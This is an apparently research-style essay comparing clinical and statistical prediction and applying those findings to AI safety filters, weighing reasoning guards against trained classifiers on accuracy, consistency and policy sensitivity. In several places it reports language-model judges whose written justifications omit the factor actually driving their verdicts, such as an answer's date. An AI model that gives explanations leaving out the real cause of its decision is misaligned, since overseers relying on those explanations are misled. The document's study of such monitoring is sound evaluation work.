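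Equal weights work because a weighted sum changes little when the sizes of its weights change, though getting the direction of a cue wrong does far more damage. Suppose two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, are on the same scale. The sum X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse, yet the two sums correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.5, as test scores and school grades might, the sums correlate at 0.93.

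Fitted weights have a weakness too, because they pick up chance patterns in the data. Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases per cue to predict new cases better than equal weights. Fitted weights clearly did better on the psychosis data, which had 78 patients per cue, but equal weights did better on the grades data, which had nine students per cue. Grove and his colleagues found that weighted equations did better than plain tallies, so many of the researchers they counted may have had enough cases.

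Dawes's simplest example has two cues. Researchers at the University of Oregon had 27 people track how often they made love and how often they fought with their partner. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting correlated at 0.40 with how happy they said they were, although neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

Someone still had to think of those two cues, and Dawes considers this the expert's real contribution. He argues that people are good at choosing what to look at and scoring it, but bad at combining the scores. In a study by Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the pathologists' own feature scores did predict survival.

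A formula's accuracy can depend heavily on how its inputs are prepared. Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to say which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and formulas built to copy their judgments were right about 72%. This looked like a rare case in which the copies did worse than the experts. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, many of which had extreme values, and 72% of the new copies beat the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better.

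### The illusion of validity

In the 1950s Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt that he knew each candidate and could foresee how well the man would do in combat. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the illusion of validity. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) attributes it to people's tendency to feel sure when the facts in front of them fit together, whether or not those facts are good evidence.

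Facts that fit together are often worse evidence than facts that don't. Suppose two cues each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. If they are independent, they will often conflict, but their sum has a correlation of 0.57 with the outcome. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, they nearly always agree, but their sum reaches only 0.41 because the second cue mostly repeats the first. The redundant pair predicts less well even though it makes a better story. The scores of some reasoning models show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

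People can also build a story from a single fact. Kahneman and Klein describe a student, Julie, who could read fluently at age four, and ask for a guess at her grades on leaving university. Most people guess grades as exceptional as her early reading, even though early reading is a weak predictor of university grades. If the correlation were 0.2 and Julie were in the top 2% for early reading, the best guess would put her grades only around the top third.

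This may be why clinicians in Grove's count did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. An interview gives them plenty of material for a story about a person, but much of it may be irrelevant or repeat what is already in the file.

Experience often fails to correct the feeling because the judge's own actions shape the results. Dawes points to admissions officers, whose promising candidates do well partly because the programme that admitted them is good. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them.

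### The broken leg

Meehl's broken-leg case is the best-known argument for letting an expert overrule a formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer who knows he has broken his leg rightly predicts that he will stay at home. Broken legs are too rare for a statistician to have found them in the data, so the formula omits them. In the lens model, the observer's knowledge counts towards C.

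Meehl doubted that clinicians could tell real exceptions to a formula from imagined ones. In their 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are allowed to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

An expert who spots every real exception can still do worse than the formula alone. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes/no predictions and gets 800 right, and ten of its 200 errors are true broken-leg cases. The expert spots all ten, but also mistakes 5% of the other 990 cases, or about 50, for broken legs. The formula was right about roughly 40 of those 50, so overruling it spoils 40 correct predictions and fixes ten by chance. With the ten real broken legs also corrected, the total is 780 correct predictions, 20 fewer than if the expert had done nothing. Overruling yes/no predictions improves accuracy only if the formula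 is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks out, and the more accurate the formula is, the harder such cases are to find.

A broken leg is also an unusually good exception, because anyone can verify it and it is nearly certain to keep a man away from the cinema. A prisoner's remorse or an applicant's charm has neither advantage, but it can seem just as decisive to someone who has built a story around it. Almost every case has something unusual about it if a person looks. Dawes adds that when an admissions committee accepts a low-scoring applicant for a special talent, it has to reject someone with a higher score, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

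The formula's mistakes are easy to notice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's rule for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although Dawes knew of no clinician who had outperformed it.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Gary Klein, Kahneman's co-author, had spent much of his career studying experts who perform well. He found that fire commanders usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if they see no problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can recognise a dangerous infection in a baby before the blood test comes back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviewers identified the signs they were using, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

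Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but they ended up agreeing on two conditions for trusting such intuitions. First, the environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert can observe have a stable relationship with what happens next. Second, the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and caring for sick babies meet both conditions reasonably well. Stock-picking fails the first, since a share's price already reflects public information about the company. Long-range political forecasting also fails it, and the experts in Tetlock's study did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

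The same professional can meet the conditions for skilled judgment in one task and not in another. An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't tell where their skill ends, so an expert's confidence is little help in deciding whether to rely on a judgment. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

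On this account, most studies in Meehl's tradition chose tasks in which experts were bound to struggle. When cues are weak, statistical analysis is better than people at finding them, and a formula uses them more consistently. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in which clinicians overlooked a strong cue that the formula used. They think formulas also outperform people when outcomes are so predictable that an occasional lapse of attention is enough to make the difference. The account also fits the finding that emergency doctors do better than parole boards, since the doctors get much quicker feedback.

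The lens model studies suggest that quick feedback may not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome after each judgment improved their performance, but telling them how the cues related to the outcome did help. Lin and colleagues' participants benefited greatly from seeing outcomes, but they were probably learning in large part how rare violent rearrests were, and a correlation doesn't measure that kind of learning.

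Formulas also need favourable conditions. Kahneman and Klein list five: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar past cases, enough benefit to justify the expense, and circumstances unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete. Loan approval meets these conditions, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers with formulas, which decide faster and at lower cost. A fire commander facing a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding has no body of similar cases to fit a formula to, and has had no chance to practise for that situation.

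## What do those findings predict for reasoning models?

A reasoning model can count as a formula under the definition used in these findings, even though it resembles a clinician in that it produces reasoning about a case and then an opinion. Grove and his colleagues counted a computer program as a mechanical rule if anyone who ran it would get the same answer, and a reasoning model with a fixed prompt and repeatable output would meet that test. Goldberg's copies were also formulas, although they imitated psychologists. The findings therefore can't be applied to safety filters simply by treating the reasoning model as the clinician and the trained classifier as the formula.

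### Expert or formula?

A mechanical rule is actuarial if it is based on past cases, as a trained classifier is. Recht's example of a mechanical rule that isn't actuarial is the set of income thresholds that decide who gets a tax credit. A prompted reasoning model that applies a written policy resembles the tax rule. It has learned from a huge amount of text, and sometimes from experts' judgments on other policies, but nobody has fitted it to labels for the policy it applies or to the traffic it will screen.

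So the comparison is mainly between a fitted rule and an unfitted one. The closest precedent is Dawes's comparison of fitted weights with equal weights, in which fitted weights did better only when there were many cases per cue. Reasoning guards such as GuardReasoner are an exception, because they train on as many labels as an encoder does. The clinical studies offer little evidence on whether the written chain of reasoning helps these models.

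Reasoning models also avoid some of the clinicians' handicaps. A psychologist who has rated 800 profiles may be tired, but a language model runs the same computation on the 800th message as on the first. The formulas were limited by using very few facts, whereas an encoder such as LeanGuard processes every word. If a message mentions a broken leg, the classifier receives that information, although its training data may include too few similar cases for it to learn what the information means. The reasoning model's only extra information is the written policy and whatever general knowledge it can apply.

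Safety filtering also differs from parole prediction in what counts as correct. Whether a parolee reoffends is a fact, but the "harmful" label on a message is usually an annotator's opinion. A classifier trained on such labels is therefore a model of human judges, much like Goldberg's.

### How repeatable the verdicts are

Karelaia and Hogarth found that inconsistency reduced human judges' accuracy about as much as poor weights did, so a language model's consistency matters too. The model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical text. In practice, servers process requests in batches, which can introduce small rounding differences. Such a difference can change one token and, because later tokens depend on it, the rest of the text.

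Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this on a task close to moderation. Language models judged each record of an AI agent's actions three times, deciding whether it was safe or unsafe under a written policy. Other studies sent the same request more than once to models that judge answers to questions: *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), and work by Rao and Callison-Burch.

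| Study | Task | Judges | Identical requests with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Did an agent act safely? | Five language models, temperature 0 | 0.7–6.8% |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Which answer is better? | Five language models of 2026 | 1.8–9.3% |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Which answer is better? | Eight decision models | 0–9.5% |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Which answer is better? | Gemini 2.5 Pro, temperature 0 | 6.4% |
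| Rao and Callison-Burch | How well does an answer meet a criterion? | One language model | 13.4% (82 requests) |

Six of the eight decision models changed at most 0.2% of their verdicts, and the highest rate came from one unusually noisy model. Verdicts changed mostly on borderline items. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 80% of the items, and when Jev changed its verdict on a chemistry answer, its average probability was always between 0.4 and 0.6.

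These rates limit how much randomness can lower accuracy. A judge whose reruns disagree 6.8% of the time departs from its usual verdict in between 3.4% and 6.8% of runs. Removing all the randomness could therefore raise its accuracy by at most 6.8 percentage points, and only if every departure were a mistake. If the judge is wrong much more often than that, most of its errors must have another source, such as how it weighs each piece of evidence.

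An operator can reduce the randomness by running the model several times and taking a majority vote, but this is expensive. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two older OpenAI models at their default temperature on closely matched answers. On average, the majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs.

Overall scores vary less from run to run than single verdicts do, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of moderation systems, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's score varied by about 0.6 points over five runs, compared with 0.1 or less for OpenAI's moderation classifier. An operator who looks only at the overall score would miss that two users can send the same message and get different verdicts.

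Strictly speaking, then, most reasoning models narrowly fail Grove's test, but some can pass it. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three language models sort thousands of German survey answers twice at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and Mistral's model produced identical output both times. But operators can't always fix the settings. Three of the seven language models that Lukassen and colleagues used don't accept a temperature setting. A provider may also update a hosted model without notice, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that a single model's treatment of the same category of content varied over time.

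### Rewording the policy

A reasoning model takes its rule from a written policy, so the rule it applies may change with the wording. Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy in ways that three annotators agreed kept its meaning, then counted how many more verdicts changed than in a rerun with the original policy. Across these rewrites, four small models changed an extra 1.1% to 7.6% of their verdicts, while the larger GPT-5.6-sol changed no extra verdicts. The most disruptive edit moved exceptions out of the individual rules and into a section at the top, which changed an extra 9.1% of the verdicts from DeepSeek's model.

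Weng and colleagues also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one covering the same risks. This changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. They conclude that the models react about as strongly to cosmetic edits as to real ones. That overstates the problem, because the models do respond to the policy's content, though imperfectly. For every model, the swap changed at least four times as many verdicts as the cosmetic edits did on average.

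The form of the question also matters. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on pairs of instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" On all four tasks, rewording reduced agreement by more than the judges' own randomness did. The loss was about three times as large for ratings from one to five as for the next most sensitive task. An operator who wants stable verdicts should therefore probably ask for a choice instead of a severity score.

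An operator normally sets the policy's wording once, so this sensitivity doesn't make the filter inconsistent from one message to the next. But someone who edits the policy only to tidy its wording may change the rule without meaning to.

### Language models against regression

The weights themselves may matter more than how consistently a model applies them, because a model can apply the wrong weights very consistently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights to the verdicts of language-model judges on subjective questions. Each judge's weights were almost the same when estimated from separate halves of the data, but the weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61.

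*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test of language models against a regression. Four language models predicted how 64,000 people in 64 countries rated their satisfaction with life in the World Values Survey, using facts such as income, health and education. Ordinary regression and Lasso, a variant that shrinks weak weights towards zero, each missed the true rating by 1.37 points on average. The language models missed by between 1.57 points (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) and 1.80 points (Gemma 3).

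Pataranutaporn and colleagues then fitted a regression to the models' predictions, as Goldberg had done with the psychologists'. All four models gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt. Three predicted that satisfaction would rise steeply with education, although it hardly does after accounting for income, marriage and work. The models also understated the differences between countries, even though they were given each person's country. After adjustment for individual circumstances, the actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points, while the predicted ones mostly stayed within half a point of zero.

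Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models rely on how people write about a subject, and people often write about education as a mark of success. Similarly, people write about dangerous gases mostly in connection with danger, so a model answering the chemicals question might give the phrase more weight than it deserves among an operator's actual users.

This was an easy setting for the regression, which could learn from about 51,000 people in the same survey. The language models were fairly small, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and were not built to reason at length, so current models may do better.

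Results on medical tasks are mixed, and the clearest failures involve base rates. In *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), about 11% of a group of heart-failure patients died. Some prompted models predicted death for nearly everyone, and one often gave those predictions a probability above 0.70. Models trained on patient records did better. Lin and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake when they got no feedback.

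*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports the same tendency for coronary artery disease. Logistic regression was right for 84.1% of patients, compared with 60.0% for Gemini and 66.7% for GPT. Both language models caught 93.3% of the sick patients, but only by calling many healthy ones sick. When the researchers added five labelled cases to the prompt, Gemini's accuracy rose to 70.0% and it raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if it had used the examples to estimate how common the disease was. However, the researchers tested the language models on only 30 patients, so changing the predictions for three of them could move accuracy by ten points.

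The best counterexample is *MedJev* (2026), which tested a decision model on hospital records without giving it any labelled cases. The model predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.879 for a logistic regression on word counts. It did less well on operational outcomes such as readmission and length of stay. Doctors' notes contain a good deal of information about how sick a patient is, but length of stay probably depends on the hospital's own practices, which a model can learn only from local data. Even a model that ranks patients well by risk may not accurately predict how many of them will die.

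We can't count on the ranking either. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found nearly the reverse in cancer patients. Language models that hadn't been trained for the task came close to specialised models in estimating how long patients would live, but were worse at telling which patients were at greater risk.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

Kahneman's illusion of validity came from facts that fitted together into a good story, and a reasoning model produces such a story for every verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as dating from either 1950 or 2025. The language-model judges consistently favoured those labelled 2025, but not one of their written justifications mentioned the date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that justifications also almost never mentioned the age of an answer's author, although a few models openly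 cited the author's education.

A model can also give different reasons for the same verdict. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges repeated more than 99% of their verdicts but often cited different evidence. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that when two models disagreed about a post on the social network Bluesky, they tended to cite different rules from the same policy. A human reviewer who read only one explanation would see a plausible rule supporting that model's decision. The explanation may still help the reviewer find the relevant rule, but its fluency is poor evidence that the verdict is correct.

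### Five predictions

Taken together, the older studies and these newer tests suggest where each kind of filter should win.

1. A trained classifier will be more accurate where labels are plentiful and both the policy and the traffic are stable. These are the conditions in which fitted weights beat unfitted ones, and in which regression beat the language models on life satisfaction.

2. A trained classifier will catch more harm where false alarms must be very rare. The threshold then has to separate harmful messages from the few harmless ones that look most like them, and a model that has never learned from the operator's traffic has a poor idea of what those are. Randomness makes this harder, because a filter that wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless messages by chance would already have used up a 1% allowance.

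3. A reasoning model will be more accurate under a new policy with few labels. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a benchmark of 50,000 social-media posts in which a policy change altered the correct label of 10,000. A classifier trained on the old labels would keep applying them, whereas the judges that Weng and colleagues tested moved in the right direction as soon as the policy changed.

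4. A reasoning model will be more accurate where the verdict takes several steps or depends on a fact that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a message asks about mixing two brands of cleaner and never mentions gas. The filter has to know what each product contains and then work out how the ingredients react. Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar pattern in the judging of answers, where Jev came within three points of GPT-6 if the text made the verdict plain, but fell behind on mathematics and code.

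5. Letting a reasoning model overrule a classifier will help only where the reasoning model has one of these advantages. On familiar traffic, a well-trained classifier leaves few errors to correct, and a model that can write a convincing argument for an exception will probably find too many exceptions, as clinicians did.

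## Does written reasoning make a safety filter more accurate?

Most of those predictions concern models that were not trained on labels for the policy they apply. Reasoning guards are trained on such labels, so researchers can test what reasoning adds by training the same model on the same labels with and without the reasoning.

### What GuardReasoner's results measure

GuardReasoner is the usual evidence that reasoning helps. To train it, Liu and colleagues started with four public datasets that had labels but no explanations. They showed GPT-4o each conversation with its correct labels and asked for the steps leading to them. GPT-4o wrote an average of 3.6 steps per conversation. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models to write such steps before giving a verdict.

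For the second stage, they had the fine-tuned model judge each training item several times with increased sampling randomness. They kept the items it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and used models trained on parts of the data to find more such items. For each item, they paired a correct output with an incorrect one and trained the model to prefer the correct one, giving slightly more weight to items it usually got wrong. This stage raised the largest model's average F1 only from 83.3 to 84.0, so most of its performance came from the first stage.

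GuardReasoner leads Llama Guard 3 by an average of 20.84 points across three benchmark tasks: spotting harmful prompts, spotting harmful responses, and telling whether the chatbot refused.

| | GuardReasoner 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 81.1 | 68.5 | 12.6 |
| Harmful responses | 81.2 | 65.0 | 16.3 |
| Refusals | 90.0 | 56.3 | 33.6 |

More than half of GuardReasoner's lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from detecting refusals, and Llama Guard 3 can only label text as safe or unsafe. Both filters are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so size and architecture can't explain the rest of the lead, but training data can. GuardReasoner learned from the training sets of several of the benchmarks, so it could have learned how those benchmarks define harmful content.

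WildGuard, a filter with 7 billion parameters that writes no reasoning, performs closer to GuardReasoner. It averaged 82.0, two points behind the largest GuardReasoner and slightly ahead of the smallest. About two thirds of GuardReasoner's training conversations came from WildGuard's training set. But WildGuard uses a different base model and was trained on less data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

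Liu and colleagues also trained Llama models on the same four datasets without reasoning. The version with 1 billion parameters averaged 74.7, compared with 81.0 for the model that had learned to reason. At 8 billion parameters, the averages were 67.5 and 83.3. These gaps aren't strong evidence for reasoning, because the larger model without it unexpectedly did worse than the smaller one. When they trained that larger model on WildGuard's data alone, it scored 87.7 on refusals. Adding the other three datasets cut that to 56.6. Neither version had learned to reason, so the lack of reasoning can't explain the drop. A problem in how they combined the datasets seems more likely.

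### Removing only the reasoning

Na ran a more controlled test in his LeanGuard study of June 2026. He trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on GuardReasoner's 127,465 training conversations, one to write the reasoning and then the verdicts, and the other to write only the verdicts. Both saw each conversation once, with the same optimizer and schedule. Na trained each version three times from different random seeds and scored it on 13 test sets covering the same three tasks. He did the same with T5, an older and smaller language model, and also trained the ModernBERT encoder, which can't write reasoning.

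| Base model | Parameters | F1 with reasoning | F1 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, the reasoning made no measurable difference. Scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so three runs per version could have missed a gain of a little under one point, but would have detected one close to the 6.3 points that Liu and colleagues found at this size.

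Even with more training, a reasoning model scored at most 0.6 points higher than the version without reasoning. One pass through the data may be too little for a model to learn to reason well, since it has far more text to learn than a model that writes only verdicts. But the released GuardReasoner of the same size had three passes as well as the preference training, and it scored 82.05 in Na's tests.

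T5 did much worse with reasoning. Na suspects that its mistakes compound because it always continues from a correct chain of reasoning during training, but has to continue from its own chain in use. He treats this result only as supporting evidence, since it may reflect a weakness of T5 more than a weakness of reasoning.

The ModernBERT encoder beat both GuardReasoner 1B and the 3B version, which scored 82.50. That comparison is less informative about reasoning, because the encoder also has newer pretraining and reads text in both directions. Na concludes only that a small one-pass classifier can be good enough. Ordinary training choices mattered as much as reasoning did. Changing the encoder's loss function lowered its score to 81.83, and training it for longer raised it to 83.37.

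The result fits a broader pattern. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2025) by Sprague and colleagues, which Na cites, found that written reasoning helps mainly in mathematics and symbolic problems. When a model multiplies two long numbers, writing down the partial products keeps them available to add. The chemicals question has no such intermediate result, so a classifier can weigh its features in one pass. In Na's tests, a weighted sum of the numbers in the encoder's representation separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.926.

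### Noisy and scarce labels

Some developers might still choose a reasoning guard in the hope that bad training labels affect it less. Na tested how much bad labels affect the encoder by flipping a random share of its training labels.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5 without reasoning | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

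LeanGuard still matched GuardReasoner 1B trained on the original labels when a tenth of LeanGuard's own training labels were randomly flipped. But Na didn't train a reasoning guard on the flipped labels, so he didn't show that reasoning guards are less robust. He argues that reasoning wouldn't help, because a chain of reasoning tends to justify a wrong verdict. That is plausible, especially for GuardReasoner's training method, in which GPT-4o would write an argument for every wrong label. Random errors are also less harmful than those of real annotators, who may make the same mistake consistently enough that the classifier learns it as part of the policy.

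Trained on a quarter of the corpus, about 32,000 conversations, the encoder scored 81.43, 0.6 points below GuardReasoner 1B trained on all of it. Na infers that the encoder is easy to retrain when a policy changes, while a reasoning guard would need new reasoning chains as well as new labels.

Reasoning guards may need even fewer examples, however. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's data with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. With 5,000 examples, the model averaged 84.2 across nine safety tests, about the same as with the full training set. With 500 examples, it averaged only 74.6 after the usual amount of training, but 82.8 after 50 passes through them. The same base model scored 83.2 when trained on all the labels without reasoning. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore call reasoning guards more data-efficient, but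 they didn't train a guard without reasoning on the small sets. Such a guard might have stopped improving just as early, as Na's encoder nearly did.

### Does the chain decide the verdict?

Na argues that written reasoning doesn't improve accuracy because the guard's verdict is largely fixed before it starts to write, and the reasoning then justifies that verdict. He offers two measurements as evidence.

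First, he had the guard write new chains for the same inputs and took a majority vote over them. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Second, he recorded the model's hidden state near the beginning, middle and end of the chain. He fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier like those in the first section, to the states at the end, where the verdict appears, and applied it to the earlier ones. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the chain and at the end.

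The first measurement, resampling, doesn't show how often reasoning changes the model's verdict, which is what Na wants to know. It compares verdicts reached after different chains of reasoning, but Na's question requires comparing them with the verdict the model would have given without reasoning. If reasoning always corrected the same wrong initial verdict, the guard would still give the same final verdict in every sample.

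The probe is better evidence because it tests the model's hidden state before the reasoning is finished. It suggests that most of the information needed for the verdict is present early. But an average can stay at 0.67 while individual cases move up and down, and a probe can find information in the hidden state that the model doesn't use for its verdict.

Na also points out that the written reasoning can't contain new information about the text, since the model produces it from the text alone. He concedes that this proves little. The product of 17 and 24 is also determined by the two numbers, but writing out the steps makes it easier to find.

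GuardReasoner's training makes his explanation more believable. GPT-4o was given the correct label before it wrote each reasoning chain, so the guard learned from arguments for a known conclusion. Sreedhar and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels, and had to filter out chains that mentioned them. Neither method gives the model many examples of reasoning that starts with the wrong verdict and then corrects it.

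### Responses and images

In July 2026 Na extended the comparison to conversations that can include images. His model, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and outputs its verdict in one pass. He removed the reasoning from the 123,093 examples used to train GuardReasoner-VL, a reasoning guard with 3 billion parameters, and trained ResponseGuard on what remained.

| F1 | ResponseGuard, no reasoning | GuardReasoner-VL, with reasoning |
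|---|---|---|
| Responses, text | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| Responses, with images | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| **Responses, overall** | **77.31** | **76.56** |
| Prompts, text | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Prompts, harmful-image set | 65.52 | 70.93 |
| Prompts, image-preference set | 82.41 | 86.47 |
| **Prompts, overall** | **75.91** | **78.71** |

The one-pass filter did slightly better on responses but clearly worse on prompts, mostly because of the two image sets. This is roughly what we would expect if reasoning helps a filter work out what a user wants, which matters more for prompts than for responses. Na accepts that a chain of reasoning may help with ambiguous intent, but the reasoning filter's advantage on text prompts was only about one point.

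He attributes the image gap to perception. Both filters process images through a vision component that their developers left unchanged during training. On images, ResponseGuard's precision fell from 81.7% to 67.7%, while its recall fell by only about five points, so it mainly raised more false alarms. The reasoning guard hardly used the image. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input, and when the guard gave its verdict, only about 6% of its attention went to the image, compared with 47% under an even spread.

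Poor perception could explain why both filters do worse on images, but it doesn't explain why the reasoning guard does better than ResponseGuard. The two filters differ in base model and size, so the gap could come from a better vision component, the extra parameters or the reasoning. Na ran no experiment to separate these possible causes, and he calls his explanation a hypothesis.

He also repeated the resampling test on the reasoning guard. Resampling its reasoning changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Verdicts were no more accurate after longer chains of reasoning than after shorter ones (correlation −0.03), though longer chains may occur on harder cases, which could hide a benefit. Reasoning could still matter slightly more for images, since more of those verdicts changed.

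*ThinkingGuard* (2026) also credits reasoning with a gain on images where each object looks harmless but the combination is dangerous. It reports that its guard performed best on every safety measure when it had both reasoning and preference training. The same base model, without training for the task, caught only 58.8% of these implied hazards. That comparison shows the value of the training, and much of the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. But recognizing that two harmless objects are dangerous together does involve an intermediate step, which the chemicals question lacks.

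### Experiments that found a gain

Sreedhar and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a very similar test a year before Na and found a gain from reasoning, although Na describes his test as one that earlier research on reasoning guards had not done. They trained two base models on WildGuard's data with and without reasoning. They also trained a dual-mode version, with reasoning in half of the examples, so that an operator could switch the reasoning on or off.

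| Average F1 over nine safety tests | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 83.2 | 80.7 |
| Trained with full reasoning | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| Trained with one sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning off | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning on | 84.6 | 83.0 |

Reasoning raised Llama's average score by 0.9 points and Gemma's by 2.3. Llama's gain depends on two of the nine tests. Its score rose by 6.9 points on OpenAI's moderation test set and by 5.9 on XSTest, a set of responses to prompts that often sound more dangerous than they are, but fell by an average of 0.7 points on the other seven. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained reasoning models on different random samples of 5,000 examples, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so much of Llama's gain could be due to chance in a single training run.

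Gemma's gain is stronger evidence that reasoning helps. About half of the gain came from OpenAI's test set, where Gemma's score rose by 10.1 points, but its score also rose by more than five points on ToxicChat and more than four on JailbreakBench. None of these test sets was part of the training data. On WildGuard's own test prompts, which resemble the training data most closely, both models did slightly worse with reasoning. So reasoning may help a guard classify text unlike its training data, even if it helps little with similar text.

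These results are compatible with Na's. His test could have missed a gain as small as Llama's, and he trained his guards on reasoning chains from GPT-4o, while NVIDIA used a stronger reasoning model and repeatedly filtered its output for repetition and rambling. Chegini and colleagues at Apple also found in 2025 that reasoning improved overall accuracy in safety detection. Reasoning probably raises small guards' F1 on standard tests by between zero and two or three points.

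A much larger gain reported for IntentionReasoner doesn't change that estimate, because its guard was scored more leniently than the others. *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 99.4 for its reasoning guard and 77.9 for GuardReasoner 8B. The IntentionReasoner guard sorts prompts into four levels of harm and can rewrite a doubtful prompt to make it safe. Shen and colleagues counted a harmless prompt as an error only if the guard refused it, so a harmless prompt that the guard labelled "borderline harmful" and rewrote still counted as a success. For the other guards, they counted every wrong label as an error.

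The evaluation also used WildGuard to decide whether a rewritten prompt was safe, so the guard was scored by the same classifier whose verdicts had served as a reward during its training. Rewriting the chemicals question to ask which products to keep apart may be a very good way to handle it, but the 21-point gap doesn't measure how much reasoning improves a verdict.

### Training with reasoning but not writing it

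The dual-mode models suggest that training a guard on reasoning can help even if it writes none when classifying texts. With reasoning switched off, the dual-mode Llama scored 84.7, which was 1.5 points more than the Llama trained without reasoning. Switching reasoning on did not improve its score. This comparison tests Na's explanation more directly than resampling does, because the same model judges the same texts with and without written reasoning. The smaller dual-mode Gemma, however, gained 1.4 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

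The length of the reasoning made no difference on the standard tests. One sentence of about 15 tokens did as well as a full chain of about 300. The sentence added 35% to the time per verdict, while the full chain added 171%. Longer reasoning usually helps in mathematics, so this is another sign that moderation is a different kind of problem. A single sentence may do little more than name the category of harm before the verdict.

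In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) replaced written reasoning with extra computation inside the model. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to write GuardReasoner's reasoning chains. Then, one at a time, they replaced the written steps with extra passes in which the model took its own last hidden state as input instead of a word. The finished guard, CoLaGuard, makes six of these passes before giving its verdicts.

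CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner 8B's average F1 (83.78 against 83.77) and took 0.34 seconds per verdict instead of 4.4, so writing out the reasoning was evidently unnecessary. The extra passes seemed to matter more, because CoLaGuard's score fell steadily as Sai and colleagues removed them, to 80.92 with none. But they had trained the model to rely on six passes, and a model trained without any might not have lost those three points. Their non-reasoning baseline, Llama Guard 3, again differs in its training data.

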